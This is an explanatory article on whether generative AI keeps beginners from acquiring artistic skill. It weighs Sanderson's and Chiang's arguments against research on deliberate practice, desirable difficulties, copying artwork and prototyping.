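# Generative AI and the Learning of Artistic Skill

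## What is the worry about AI and artistic skill?

Generative AI is software that produces images, text, music or video from a written request or an example. Someone who cannot draw or has never written a story can type a sentence and get a finished illustration or a story of almost any length. Critics worry that beginners who rely on such tools will never learn to draw or write, because people have usually learned by doing the work that the software now does for them. Defenders reply that beginners can also learn from the tools, or that using them well takes skills of its own.

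The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson bases the worry on his own apprenticeship in *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (2026), a talk he gave in 2025 at Dragonsteel Nexus, a convention for his readers. He wrote five unsold novels before *Elantris*, the book in which he says he emerged as the author he would become. He began *White Sand Prime* at nineteen, writing by hand in notebooks in Korea. He now calls it "truly awful", a mixture of *Dune*, *Les Misérables* and *The Wheel of Time*, though it had one idea of his own, a hero with weak magic who has to win by understanding how magic works. *Star's End* still borrowed from other authors, but less. *Lord Mastrell* had tighter plotting and a world that began to feel original. He tried out twists in *Knight Life*, and in *The Sixth Incarnation of Pandora* he started to respond to the science fiction and fantasy he had read instead of copying it.

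Sanderson concedes that anyone in the hall could prompt a better book than *White Sand Prime*. He admits that in an informal test he could not tell a passage by the novelist Robin Hobb from a machine's. He thought language models still handled long fiction very poorly when he spoke, but he allows that they may one day write better books than he does. His complaint is that AI art products "steal the opportunity for growth from us", and it applies however good the software becomes. With a good enough model at nineteen, he would have had a better first novel but, on this view, would never have written *Elantris*.

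The speech conflates a causal claim with a claim about value. The causal claim is that writing bad novels taught the speaker to write, and that a person who skips that stage will lack even the skill to refine a prompt. The value claim is that the change in the writer matters most, and that the finished book is a "receipt" or a "diploma". A reader who cares only about having good books could accept the causal claim and still not be worried.

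The story is suggestive but thin evidence for the causal claim. It is one successful man's account of his own past, and it leaves out people who wrote five bad novels and whose sixth was also bad. It shows that practice came before skill, but nobody knows what he would have become with a good editor after the second book, or with a chatbot that criticised his drafts.

Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang says that a student who has ChatGPT write an essay is "bringing a forklift into the weight room". He made the comparison in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview that followed his lecture at Princeton. People lift weights to get stronger, not because the weights need to be moved. The analogy fits college essays very well, since nobody needs another one, but it fits novels and songs less well, since people do want those.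 It also assumes that a beginner learns nothing by watching a machine do the work, which is true of building muscle but much less obviously true of learning to write.

This worry about learning is separate from the disputes over copyright, artists' jobs and whether AI output is art. Both writers say they would still object to the tools if the complaints about training data and environmental damage no longer applied.

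### What the tools do for a beginner

Uses of AI range from generating an entire work to generating none of it. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, a romance novelist who publishes under 21 pen names, told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025. That is roughly a novel every two days, and no one could write much of the prose by hand at that rate.

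Many beginners want more modest help from AI. The novice visual artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) wanted help gathering references, trying variations and understanding how an image is made, while keeping creative control as they learned. Some feared that AI would limit their personal style. The tool in *Artly* (2026) gives digital artists feedback on pictures they have made and does not make pictures for them. Many participants said it was the first generative AI they had seen that could benefit artists, though the study did not test whether the feedback improved anyone's drawing. Marian Stan, in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, argues that AI can give aspiring novelists editorial advice they have long struggled to get.

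Between these extremes, AI does part of the work, such as continuing a paragraph, cleaning up a line drawing or adding chords to a melody. One program can often do all of these jobs. A chatbot that can write a chapter can also list the weak points in one its user wrote, so an observer can learn very little about what a beginner is practising from which product they use.

### The terms of the dispute

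Craft is the ability to carry out an intention in a medium. An illustrator who wants to draw a tired hand resting on a table, and can make its weight show, has craft. Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse, whether one's own or other people's, and to say or sense why. A songwriter who plays two versions of a chorus and hears that one drags is using taste. People can have either without much of the other. Many good film critics could not direct a scene, and some skilled illustrators cannot tell which of their own drawings is dull.

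Much of the academic writing uses "judgment" for something close to taste. In *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) use it for a largely tacit ability to discern what a work needs when no rule gives the answer. They argue that this ability forms through friction, the resistance of the work itself, as when an approach shows its limits halfway through or an idea holds together only after the maker has struggled with it.

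Assisted performance is how good a person's work is while they are using AI. Unaided performance is how good their work is without it, and is the usual test of whether they have learned anything. For example, pitch correction software moves a singer's wrong notes to the right ones, so a recording can be in tune even if the singer can't hold a tune. The singer's recordings could improve for years while their concerts without the software stayed the same. A sceptic may fairly ask how much unaided skill matters if the software is always available, since nobody tests photographers without their cameras. Even then, testing people without the software shows whether the skill is their own.

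Offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool. A painter who traces a projected photograph offloads the judging of proportions, and a novelist who asks a chatbot for ten possible endings offloads some of the inventing. Offloading harms learners when it replaces the skill they are trying to practise, so tracing does a great deal of harm to a student of drawing but little to a student of colour.

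Studies of learning usually report their results as effect sizes, written d or g. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose two classes draw the same chair without help, and teachers mark the drawings out of 100. If one class averages 65, the other averages 60, and marks typically spread about 10 points around the average, the gap is half the spread, so d = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two classes overlap a lot. If marks follow a bell curve, about 31% of the better class would score below the weaker class's average.

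### Never learning and forgetting

The phrase "losing skills to AI" covers two different harms. One is failure to acquire, in which a beginner never gains a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. For example, a teenager who generates every illustration may never learn to draw a face. The other is skill loss, in which a person loses some of a skill through disuse. A professional portraitist who generates likenesses for five years may find that they now draw less fluently.

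The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes "deskilling", in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never gets good. Doctors and programmers have been quicker than artists to name this difference. In The Week's *‘Deskilling’*, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, applies the newer term, "never-skilling", to medical trainees.

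*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge, describes one case that suggests AI use can erode a skill and another that suggests it can keep people from acquiring one. Before AI assistance became routine in their practice, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. Afterward, that figure fell to 22.4%. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI help scored about 17% lower on a test of understanding, code reading and debugging, although some ways of using the AI preserved learning.

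Losing a skill and failing to acquire one require different evidence. A researcher can detect loss by comparing the portraitist's skill now with their skill five years ago. The teenager has no earlier skill to measure against, so the researcher needs a comparable group of teenagers who learned without the tool. Failure to acquire a skill is also harder to notice in oneself, because the teenager has no memory of drawing better that would make them feel the stiffness the portraitist feels. A finding about one harm does not carry over to the other, because a person who once had a skill may be able to rebuild it with practice, while a person who never had it would have to learn it from the beginning.

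Some of the literature does not clearly separate losing a skill from failing to acquire one. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes that sustained reliance on AI weakens people's ability to come up with ideas. It draws an analogy with the effects of search engines on memory and of satellite navigation on the sense of direction. Its terms "erosion" and "atrophy" describe skill loss, but it also raises a concern about what AI may prevent people from becoming. The paper offers a hypothesis and ways to test it, but no results. Sanderson's worry, like the argument that follows, is about failing to acquire skill.

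### The argument in steps

Written out, the case against letting beginners lean on AI has five premises:

1. People acquire artistic skill by making things and failing at them.
2. Generative AI removes the making.
3. Beginners will use it in the way that removes the making.
4. Nothing equivalent replaces the lost practice.
5. The resulting loss matters morally.

The first four premises imply that many beginners who would otherwise have learned an art will not learn it. The fifth gives a reason to object to that outcome. The argument works only if all five premises are true, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

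Saharan and colleagues describe skill as coming from making and failing. In their example, a designer sketching a layout draws a line, tries a composition, redraws it, and learns something about the problem from what doesn't quite work. With enough practice, the designer learns to see which lines work. This mechanism is plausible, and the people proposing it teach and practise design, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure the effect. The claim could mean that making and failing is one way to become skilled, or that it is the only way. Experiments would support the stronger claim if learners who made things and failed did better unaided than learners who spent the same hours studying finished work or following instructions. Equal results would refute it. Experiments could also show that the making matters but the failing is incidental.

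Whether AI removes the making depends on what the user still has to decide. In *The medium is the mimicry*, Lebakeng (2026) makes the philosophical case that it does, but only for text-to-image generation, where the user supplies nothing but a written prompt. Photography also took over a job that painters did by hand, but Lebakeng argues that the camera moved the difficulty from the hand to the eye. A photographer still has to wait for the light, choose the moment and struggle against the apparatus. A person writing prompts, on this account, narrows down words in a space that the system has already computed, and works with no material. Lebakeng leaves out image-to-image tools, where the artist supplies a picture and responds to the result, because these may stay closer to bodily making.

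Saharan and colleagues present the opposing view through an imaginary "Enthusiast", who points out that a prompt can go wrong too, and that fixing it forces people to work out what they want. Their "Skeptic" concedes the point but distinguishes resistance that teaches something about the work from resistance that teaches how to manage the system. Lebakeng's argument depends heavily on this distinction. It gives good reason to think that prompting is difficult in a different way from drawing, but it does not follow that the new difficulty teaches nothing. Recordings of people at work would help here. If users accept the first or second output, the premise looks right for them. If they reject, redraw and recombine for hours, the tool has removed only some of the making.

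The software's capabilities cannot tell us how beginners will use it. Commercial pressure pushes towards generating whole works. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report, Hart found that Amazon's Kindle algorithm favours authors who can publish a book at least once a month. The novice artists who wanted references and explanations suggest the opposite, though what people tell a researcher they want differs from what they do just before a deadline. Better evidence would record what beginners ask for over months and show what they would have done without AI. The second part matters because someone who generates a picture for a birthday card, and was never going to take up drawing, has not lost any skill they would otherwise have learned.

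The worry depends most on the claim that nothing equivalent replaces the lost practice, which people who describe their own apprenticeship tend not to argue for. A beginner might learn from the examples the tool produces, get criticism that no teacher was available to give, attempt more ambitious projects, or spend the saved hours practising something else. Saharan and colleagues' Enthusiast adds that earlier tools shaped the skills of earlier artists too, so the skills artists used to acquire have no special authority. The direct test is to have one group practise with AI and another without it for the same amount of time, then compare their unaided work. If the AI group does as well, something replaced the lost practice, even if no one can say what. The answer might differ between craft and taste, since looking at a thousand generated images could conceivably improve a beginner's taste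 but not their craft. It might also differ between an afternoon's exercise, which is much easier to study, and the years that Sanderson spent on his five novels.

No experiment can show that the loss matters morally, but some facts bear on the question: whether people who skipped the craft come to regret it, whether they can work without relying on the software's makers, and whether an art form runs short of people able to renew it. Another question is whether the process has value in itself, apart from any skill it leaves behind. Sanderson's word "steal" is strong, because stealing means taking something without consent, and a beginner who picks up a tool seems to have consented. The best defence of the word is that beginners may not know what they are giving up, because people need some taste already to recognise its value.

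### How many people share the worry

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, conducted with the polling company Gallup in October 2025. Of these, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes people less smart and 62% that it makes people learn less. Even so, 45% had used AI for writing in the previous month and 35% had used it to generate images.

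The percentages make opinion look firmer than it was. Respondents chose among six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the percentages count slight agreement the same as strong agreement. The average answer on learning was 3.99, about a third of a standard deviation from the midpoint of 3.5 towards agreement (d = 0.34). Agreement was stronger on laziness (d = 0.66). The paper's supplement words the item on learning as "AI reduces people's ability to learn", which is a stronger claim than that people learn less.

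Later polling found similar unease among a slightly wider age group. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), eight in ten Americans aged 14 to 29 thought it very or somewhat likely that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share was 83% among the adults and 74% among schoolchildren, in a sample of 1,572. The question was somewhat leading, because it described a tool built for speed before asking about learning. The poll also found that 38% expected AI to do more harm than good to creativity.

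People seem to worry more about AI's effect on other people's creativity than on their own. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 53% of adults thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% thought it would improve it. Among those under 30, 61% expected it to get worse. In *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked adults the following February how chatbots affected their own creativity. About one in five said chatbots helped and 11% said they hurt; among those under 30, the figures were 25% and 20%. The two questions differ, since the first was about AI's effect on people in general and the second was about chatbots in the respondent's own life, and about half of adults do not use chatbots. Some of the gap may also be self-flattery. But a beginner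 who had failed to acquire a skill would have trouble recognizing it, so people's milder answers about themselves are weak evidence that AI isn't harming their skills.

These surveys measure opinion, and none covered learning to draw, compose or write fiction. Opinions about learning can be wrong. Lira and colleagues showed 150 people the design of an experiment on writing cover letters and asked which kind of practice would teach more. Nearly two thirds ranked practising alone above practising with AI, but in the experiment, people who had practised with AI later wrote better letters without it than those who had practised alone.

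## How does practice produce artistic skill?

Artistic skill consists of several abilities, and someone learning to draw can acquire some of them without drawing. This qualifies the first premise of the case against letting beginners rely on AI, that people acquire artistic skill by making things and failing at them.

### What changes in a beginner

In a six-session drawing course from Smithsonian Associates, an adult education programme in Washington, students first draw a self-portrait as a record of their initial skill. They then work on edges and space, how objects relate to one another, and light and shadow.

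A beginner draws a face with the eyes near the top of the head because she is drawing what she believes about faces and overlooks the forehead. Eyes sit about halfway down. She finds the mistake by measuring with her pencil at arm's length, and after some weeks she can judge the proportion without measuring. A music student similarly learns to hear that a chord has changed before being able to name it. A teacher or a printed grid could show the beginner where the eyes go, so she doesn't strictly need to draw to learn this. She does seem to need to make her own guesses, because she can't find out that her judgment is wrong until she has relied on it.

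A student learning to draw portraits also learns to plan. Early on, she starts with the lashes of the left eye and runs out of paper before she reaches the right ear. Later, she sketches the whole head lightly, checks its tilt and draws the lashes last. *Mechanisms of Creativity Differences Between Art and Non-art Majors* reports that a researcher, Eindhoven, watched painters and non-painters sketch and found that the painters worked in four stages, including experimenting and reorganising, while the non-painters showed no such order. Painting may have taught them this, or people who plan may be more likely to keep painting. Either way, planning means making decisions, which people can practise without drawing. An art director could practise it by telling an assistant where to put every mass in a picture, as could a novelist by working out which chapter should reveal the murderer.

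Someone learning to draw makes wobbly lines and presses too hard, and she can only improve her motor control by practising herself. Researchers have measured this kind of improvement better in musicians than in artists. *Brain plasticity in response to artistic and non-artistic training* (Arkhipova, Hok and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 15 children had half-hour keyboard lessons every week for about 15 months. Their fingers became more dexterous, and changes in brain areas for movement and hearing accompanied the improvement. The difficulty of writing a novel, by contrast, has almost nothing to do with motor control. An image generator therefore takes over both the manual work and many of the decisions, while a chatbot that drafts a chapter takes over only decisions.

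A student who practices portraits builds up a stock of solutions. She learns, for example, that a nose needs hardly any outline if the shadow underneath is right, and that hair works better as four or five masses than as strands. Such a stock can become very large. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, cite an estimate that a chess master knows about as much chess as an adult knows vocabulary. The student can collect many of her solutions by looking at other people's work, but choosing the one that suits a particular nose is a separate skill.

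Finally, she begins to notice her own errors. At first she can tell that the drawing looks wrong but not why. Later she holds it up to a mirror, sees that one eye is too large, and corrects it before she has drawn the mouth. She could also spot a bad ear in a generated portrait, but she wouldn't learn from it that she tends to draw ears too small.

### Deliberate practice

Drawing a lot does not guarantee any of these changes. Ericsson, a psychologist who studied experts, and his colleagues used the term deliberate practice for activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance". The learner puts effort into a task that suits what she already knows, gets prompt and informative feedback, and repeats the task or a similar one. They contrast this with play, which people do for enjoyment, and with work, where people must perform well immediately and so rely on methods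 they trust. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face five to fifteen pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred. Similarly, a beginner who draws ears badly gets to draw at most two per portrait, but she could fill a page with forty and check each against a photograph.

Without this kind of effort, people often stop improving even as they gain experience. Typesetters with around ten years in the trade raised their output by 58% to 97% over twenty weeks once their employer offered a bonus. They had stopped improving long before they reached the limit of their ability.

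The best-known evidence comes from 30 violin students in West Berlin. Their professors picked ten who might become international soloists and ten who were good, and the researchers recruited another ten from the department that trained music teachers. By their own estimates, the best group had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by the age of 18, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. The students also rated how much various activities improved their playing. They gave practising alone 9.82 out of 10 and playing alone for fun 5.67, although the two would look similar to an observer.

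The evidence on writers is in years rather than hours. Ericsson and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 famous nineteenth-century poets and authors, who published their first work at an average age of 24 and their greatest at 34. Sanderson's five unsold novels fit this pattern, as do the childhood drawings of Klee, Toulouse-Lautrec and Picasso, a fair number of which are awkward. Like Sanderson's story, though, these figures leave out people who kept practicing and didn't improve.

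It is also unclear how much of an artist's apprenticeship counts as deliberate practice. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, show that Ericsson sometimes required a teacher to design the exercises and sometimes let performers design their own. A novelist who drafts book after book alone, trying to fix the faults of the last one, meets only the looser definition. Feedback is a harder problem, because Ericsson and colleagues say that even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback. If they are right, solitary novelists who improve must supply their own feedback, which takes some taste to begin with.

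### How much practice explains

Ericsson and colleagues claimed that differences in practice largely account for differences in how well people end up performing. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, tested the claim by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. In music, the average correlation between accumulated practice and performance was 0.46. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation explained:

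share explained = r² = 0.46² ≈ 0.21

Practice accounted for about 21% of the variation among musicians and 4% in education. The corrected shares in the *Corrigendum* (2018) are 23% for music, 5% for education and 14% across all fields.

If practice and performance both follow bell curves, a share of 23% means that the half of musicians who practised more would outperform the other half by roughly d = 0.8, a large effect. The education figure is a poor guide to art school because it comes mostly from university students' course grades and grade averages. The researchers also searched for studies of art and writing, but none of their five categories is drawing or fiction, so the music figure is the closest they come to an estimate for the arts.

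Some of the other 77% is due to bad measurement, since people have to remember how much they practised at the age of nine. Under a plausible assumption about how unreliable the measures are, practice explains 33% of the variation in music, up from the original 21%. But in studies where people logged their hours as they went along, practice explained only 5% of the variation across all fields. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that starting age, general intelligence and working memory, which is the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, may also explain some of the variation. Pianists with more working memory were better at sight-reading even after the researchers allowed for practice. In a study of chess players that Hambrick and colleagues describe, one person reached master level after about 3,000 hours and another after more than 23,000.

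The violin result has held up only in part. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland, this time with interviewers who did not know which group a student belonged to. The least accomplished group had again practised far less than the others, averaging 4,558 hours by the age of 18. But the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones. The best averaged 8,224 hours and the good ones 9,844, a difference that could easily be chance. Group differences in practice were about half as large as in Berlin (26% of the variation against 48%).

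None of these figures measures what would happen to a musician who skipped practice. Hambrick and colleagues accept that nobody becomes expert without some kind of training, but point out that this doesn't bear directly on how much training explains the differences between people. If ten violinists had each practised for exactly 6,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. Macnamara and colleagues also left out experiments that trained some people and not others, the studies that would bear most directly on AI. So critics of AI can't treat the 23% as the share of a skill that a beginner forgoes by generating pictures, nor can defenders treat the remaining 77% as the share that would develop anyway.

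### Difficulties that help

Learners also gain more from some hours of practice than from others, and they are bad at judging which hours help most. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the phrase "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make people perform worse during practice but remember or apply more later. Three well-known examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and having learners recall an answer before looking it up.

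Bjork's explanation starts from the difference between performance and learning. Someone who draws thirty noses in a row improves quickly, partly because she can repeat what she just did while it is fresh in her mind. If she alternates noses, ears and hands, she has to work out how to begin each time, and her drawings look worse that afternoon. But when she draws a new face a week later, she has to retrieve the right approach from memory, and alternating has given her more practice at doing that.

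Bjork and Nate Kornell found this pattern with paintings. They showed people landscapes by a dozen artists, grouping some artists' works together and mixing up the others'. People were later better at recognising new paintings by the artists whose work they had seen mixed, although most believed grouping had taught them at least as well. The study tested people's ability to tell styles apart, which is closer to taste than to craft, and did not involve any drawing.

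The idea of desirable difficulties helps the critics of AI, but less than it might seem to. It gives a reason not to treat a beginner's good-looking assisted work, or her own feeling that she is learning, as proof that she is. However, a difficulty helps when overcoming it exercises the ability she is trying to gain. A blunt pencil makes drawing harder without teaching her anything about faces, and she also learns nothing from a task so hard that she gives up. Showing that AI makes art easier therefore does not show that it removes a useful difficulty. Productive failure, in which learners attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the solution, is a special case that researchers have tested in separate experiments.

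### Evidence from drawing

Few experiments have tested what practice does for people who draw. *How learning visual art improves creativity and changes the brain* (Popa, 2017) summarises one by Alexander Schlegel and eight colleagues. They followed 35 undergraduates for three months, 17 taking introductory painting or drawing and 18 taking organic chemistry. All the students took tests at the start and end and had monthly brain scans. The art students got better at gesture drawing, in which they had 30 seconds to capture a pose. They also improved at creative thinking, which the researchers measured with a standard test that uses pictures. The scans showed changes in the white matter at the front of their brains. Their perception and their ability to represent objects accurately changed no more than the chemistry students' did.

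That last result fits poorly with the common idea that learning to draw is mainly learning to see. After three months, these students had apparently become better at turning what they saw into marks, but their seeing had not measurably improved. Accurate seeing may take longer than a term to develop, or the tests, which included visual illusions, may have missed the kind of seeing that a portraitist needs. With 17 art students, a modest improvement could also have gone undetected.

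The comparison with chemistry shows that a drawing course teaches something that a chemistry course does not. It can't show that the students' own drawing was responsible, because a course also includes demonstrations, criticism and the chance to see other students' work. Students who sign up for painting may also be more ready to improve at it than students who sign up for chemistry.

In *How Copying Artwork Affects Students’ Artistic Creativity*, Kentaro Ishibashi and Takeshi Okada divided 30 undergraduates with no recent training in drawing into three groups and had them come in on three days, for about 90 minutes a day. On the first day, everyone made two original drawings of objects such as a cocktail glass. On the second, two groups copied two abstract drawings by a Japanese artist while trying to imagine what the artist had intended, and the third group made two more original drawings.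 On the third day, everyone drew either an orange and a shell or a pepper and a pinecone. Students in one copying group and in the group that had never copied had to make an original drawing, while those in the other copying group had to work in the artist's style.

Two professional artists, who did not know which group a drawing came from, scored the students' original drawings on 17 items covering attractiveness, originality and technical skill. The students who had copied improved more between the first day and the third than those who had not. The copiers who were free to draw as they liked had styles of their own and had not simply absorbed the artist's. They used about 10 elements in each picture, while the group told to imitate him filled theirs with simple repeated shapes, about 24 elements in each.

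The students' comments suggest how copying helped. Most began by believing that a drawing should look realistic. Of the ten students who copied and then drew freely, seven made conventionally realistic pictures on the first day, before copying, and only two did on the third. Among those who never copied, the number rose from eight to nine, and half of them said they had run out of ideas and just sketched what was in front of them. *Facilitating Creative Drawing by Copying Art Works by Others* (2010), a later account of the experiment, adds that the copiers had come to see their own impression of an object as worth drawing.

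The students spent about forty minutes copying, which also forced them to compare their drawings with the artist's. One student remarked that the artist's lines ended smoothly while his or her own stopped tightly. Another asked why the artist had drawn a particular horizontal line, and a third decided that stronger lines were needed. A person who receives a finished picture can ask the same questions but has little reason to. A copier has to work out which line came first and how hard the artist pressed, because the picture does not show either. The copier also has a drawing of their own to compare with the original, which a beginner who only receives a picture does not, and every difference is evidence of how the copier sees and draws.

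This contrast is an inference, because no group in the experiment was simply given pictures. Prolonged looking at unfamiliar art can also make people's own drawings more creative, so attention may matter more here than the physical act of copying. The source of the copied image would also matter little, and a student could spend forty minutes copying an AI-generated image.

The experiment's scoring also has a weakness. Both judges were modern artists, and copying abstract work made the students' drawings less realistic. The judges may have been rewarding the move towards abstraction, in which case the students had learned what such judges like. Only two of the 17 items concerned technique, and the last drawing came a day after the copying. The students mostly gained a wider idea of what a drawing could be. That is valuable, but drawing a realistic portrait of someone's brother would take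 much more.

### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described learning as a progression from rules to intuition. A novice portraitist follows a rule, such as putting the eyes halfway down the head. With experience she learns when the rule misleads, such as when the sitter looks down. Then she has to decide what matters most in each drawing, and starts to feel responsible for how it turns out. Eventually she sees at once that the jaw is wrong and corrects it without consulting a rule, and might be unable to say how she knew.

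Cheng Sumei, a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, used this account to argue against relying on AI in *人工智能“赋艺” 人不能“失艺”* (2026), an October essay whose title means roughly that people must not lose their art while AI lends them some. Cheng credits Dreyfus with seven levels: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient, expert, master and innovator. Learners at the first three depend on rules and analysis. By the last three, knowledge and rules have become part of their artistic judgment. Because this happens through continuous bodily practice, Cheng argues, nobody can call up artistic ability from outside like a stored resource. Cheng expects artists who hand their practice over to AI to lose both inventiveness and manual skill, gradually and in ways that are hard to see. Cheng does not reject the tools and thinks working with AI can give artists room to reflect without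 social pressure, but believes a person has to become an artist first and that it is naive to expect to do so by interacting with AI.

Cheng conflates working artists losing skill with aspiring artists failing to acquire it, and offers no data on either. The stages of skill don't provide that evidence, because they describe the order in which abilities tend to appear, not what produces them. Even if portraitists move from rules to intuition, the intuition could come from drawing, from looking at thousands of faces, or from years of criticism.

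Ericsson's typesetters had a decade of practice and worked fluently, but they were still working well below their potential. Such fluency is easy to mistake for expertise, so a person who works by intuition has not necessarily reached one of the upper levels.

The model is also based on people who learned before generative AI existed. Every master available to study had learned through long practice, so studying them could not show whether there is another way to master an art.

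## Do people need to make bad art first?

Artists usually describe their early work as bad, and many advise beginners to make a lot of work, expect it to be poor, and keep going. This advice combines three claims: early work is usually bad, making bad work helps people improve, and nobody can become good without making it. The first is easy to show, but it does little to show that making bad work helps, let alone that it is necessary.

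Nearly everyone who speaks French well once spoke it badly. They may have learned from their mistakes, or they may have learned from lessons and conversation and made mistakes along the way. Bad art raises the same question, which only a comparison with beginners who spent the same hours in another way could answer. A single good artist who never made bad art would show that making it isn't necessary, but critics of AI don't strictly need to claim that it is. If making bad art is only the most reliable way to gain skill, a beginner who avoids it is probably still worse off. But if it isn't necessary, another use of her time might work as well, possibly one that involves AI.

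Success stories like Sanderson's can't show whether making bad art helps, because they leave out the people who made it and never improved. Suppose 1,000 people each write five bad novels and 50 of them then write a good one. A journalist who interviews the 50 will hear from all of them that the bad novels came first. The journalist would hear the same if 500 had succeeded, or if the bad novels had taught nobody anything and the 50 had improved by reading.

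*The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024) draws on 11 studies to show that people overestimate how often others improve after failing. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* (2024) gives some of the figures. Participants guessed that 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on their second attempt, but only 35% do. In another study, researchers asked oncology nurses a question with two possible answers, told those who chose wrongly that they were wrong, and later asked them again. With only two options, this feedback revealed the right answer, but only about half chose it the second time, no better than guessing. Other nurses had predicted that about 86% would.

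Lauren Eskreis-Winkler, who led that research, had earlier reviewed why failure teaches so little. In *You think failure is hard*, she and Fishbach point out that people look away from their failures to protect their egos, and that failure carries less direct information than success. A student whose portrait looks wrong learns only that at least one of many decisions was a mistake. But failure may still be useful. Kellogg Insight also mentions scientists who narrowly missed an important grant and went on to more professional success than those who narrowly won one. People just above and just below a cut-off are much alike, so the near miss itself may have helped. These scientists, however, already knew how to do research.

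### Ira Glass's gap

Gruber (2011) quotes the main part of a well-known account of being a beginner by the American radio producer Ira Glass. Glass says people go into creative work because they have good taste, but for the first couple of years what they make isn't good. They can tell, and it disappoints them, so many quit. Most of the people he knows who do interesting creative work went through years of this disappointment. Jane Friedman's *On tastemakers and making* describes an animated version, with more than 1.4 million views on Vimeo, in which Glass urges beginners to keep going and says he also took years to satisfy himself.

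Glass at least mentions the people who quit, but the people he knows who do interesting work are all people who didn't. His account can reassure a beginner that disappointment is normal, but she can't use it to predict whether she will get past it, because people who were never going to improve could have felt just as disappointed.

Glass does offer a mechanism, though. A beginner with good taste can see that her work falls short without a teacher, but the disappointment also makes her want to stop. An image generator can give her a picture that satisfies her taste without improving her own ability. If she would otherwise have kept practicing, she may lose the discomfort that would have motivated her. But Glass thinks many people quit anyway, and if he is right, AI diverts far fewer future artists than the number of beginners who use it.

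### The pottery class

In *Art & Fear*, the photographers David Bayles and Ted Orland tell of a ceramics teacher who divided a class in two. He graded one half on quantity alone, with fifty pounds of pots earning an A and forty a B. The other half needed to make only one pot, but it had to be perfect. The best pots all came from the students graded on quantity, who had kept making pots and learning from their mistakes while the others theorised about perfection.

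The pottery class was actually a photography class. The writer Austin Kleon found the story told about photographs in James Clear's book *Atomic Habits*, with a hundred photos earning an A and ninety a B. Clear had corresponded with Orland, who explained in 2016 that the photographer Jerry Uelsmann had used this scheme to motivate beginners at the University of Florida. Orland and Bayles changed the medium to pottery because they were both photographers and wanted a wider range of examples. Orland called the story true, allowing for "some literary license in the retelling".

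Something like this probably happened, but the evidence is a secondhand account of one teacher's recollection. The story leaves out how many students there were, who judged the photographs, and whether the judge knew which half of the class had taken each one. The perfectionists also seem to have made almost nothing, so at most the story shows that making photographs teaches more than talking about them.

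Even perfect records would leave a statistical problem. A student who takes a hundred photographs has a hundred chances of a good one. If her photographs vary around her usual standard along a bell curve, then on average:

best of 1 = usual standard

best of 100 ≈ usual standard + 2.5 standard deviations

The students who worked for quantity would win easily even if none of them had learned anything, because they had more photographs to choose from. To find out whether they had learned anything, Uelsmann would have needed to ask every student for one more photograph and compare those. For the same reason, a person who generates a hundred AI images and keeps the best looks more skilled than they are.

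Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) came closer to a proper test in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*. They gave 28 students 25 minutes to design a container that would protect a raw egg from a fall. One group got a full carton of eggs and was encouraged to try test drops, while the other could build but not test. Everyone then put their designs aside and built one final container from fresh materials. The testers' containers survived drops of 6.1 feet on average, compared with 3.3 feet for the other group. Testers who were new to the exercise did about as well as non-testers who had done it before.

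A designer testing a container with a dropped egg gets much clearer feedback than a painter gets from a painting, because the egg immediately either breaks or survives. Even so, one participant's containers kept failing from low heights, and he never realized that his wooden frame for holding the egg could easily crack it.

*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) reports a later experiment that held the number of attempts constant. Each of 33 people designed five draft web adverts for a magazine and then a final one, with the same time and amount of criticism. Some read the criticism after every draft. Others made three drafts before reading any, then two more before reading the rest. The final adverts by those who waited drew more clicks and higher ratings from editors and advertising professionals.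 Nearly half of those who got criticism after every draft reacted badly to it, and none of the others did. Making several pieces before getting criticism may let people compare them, and may make the criticism easier to bear.

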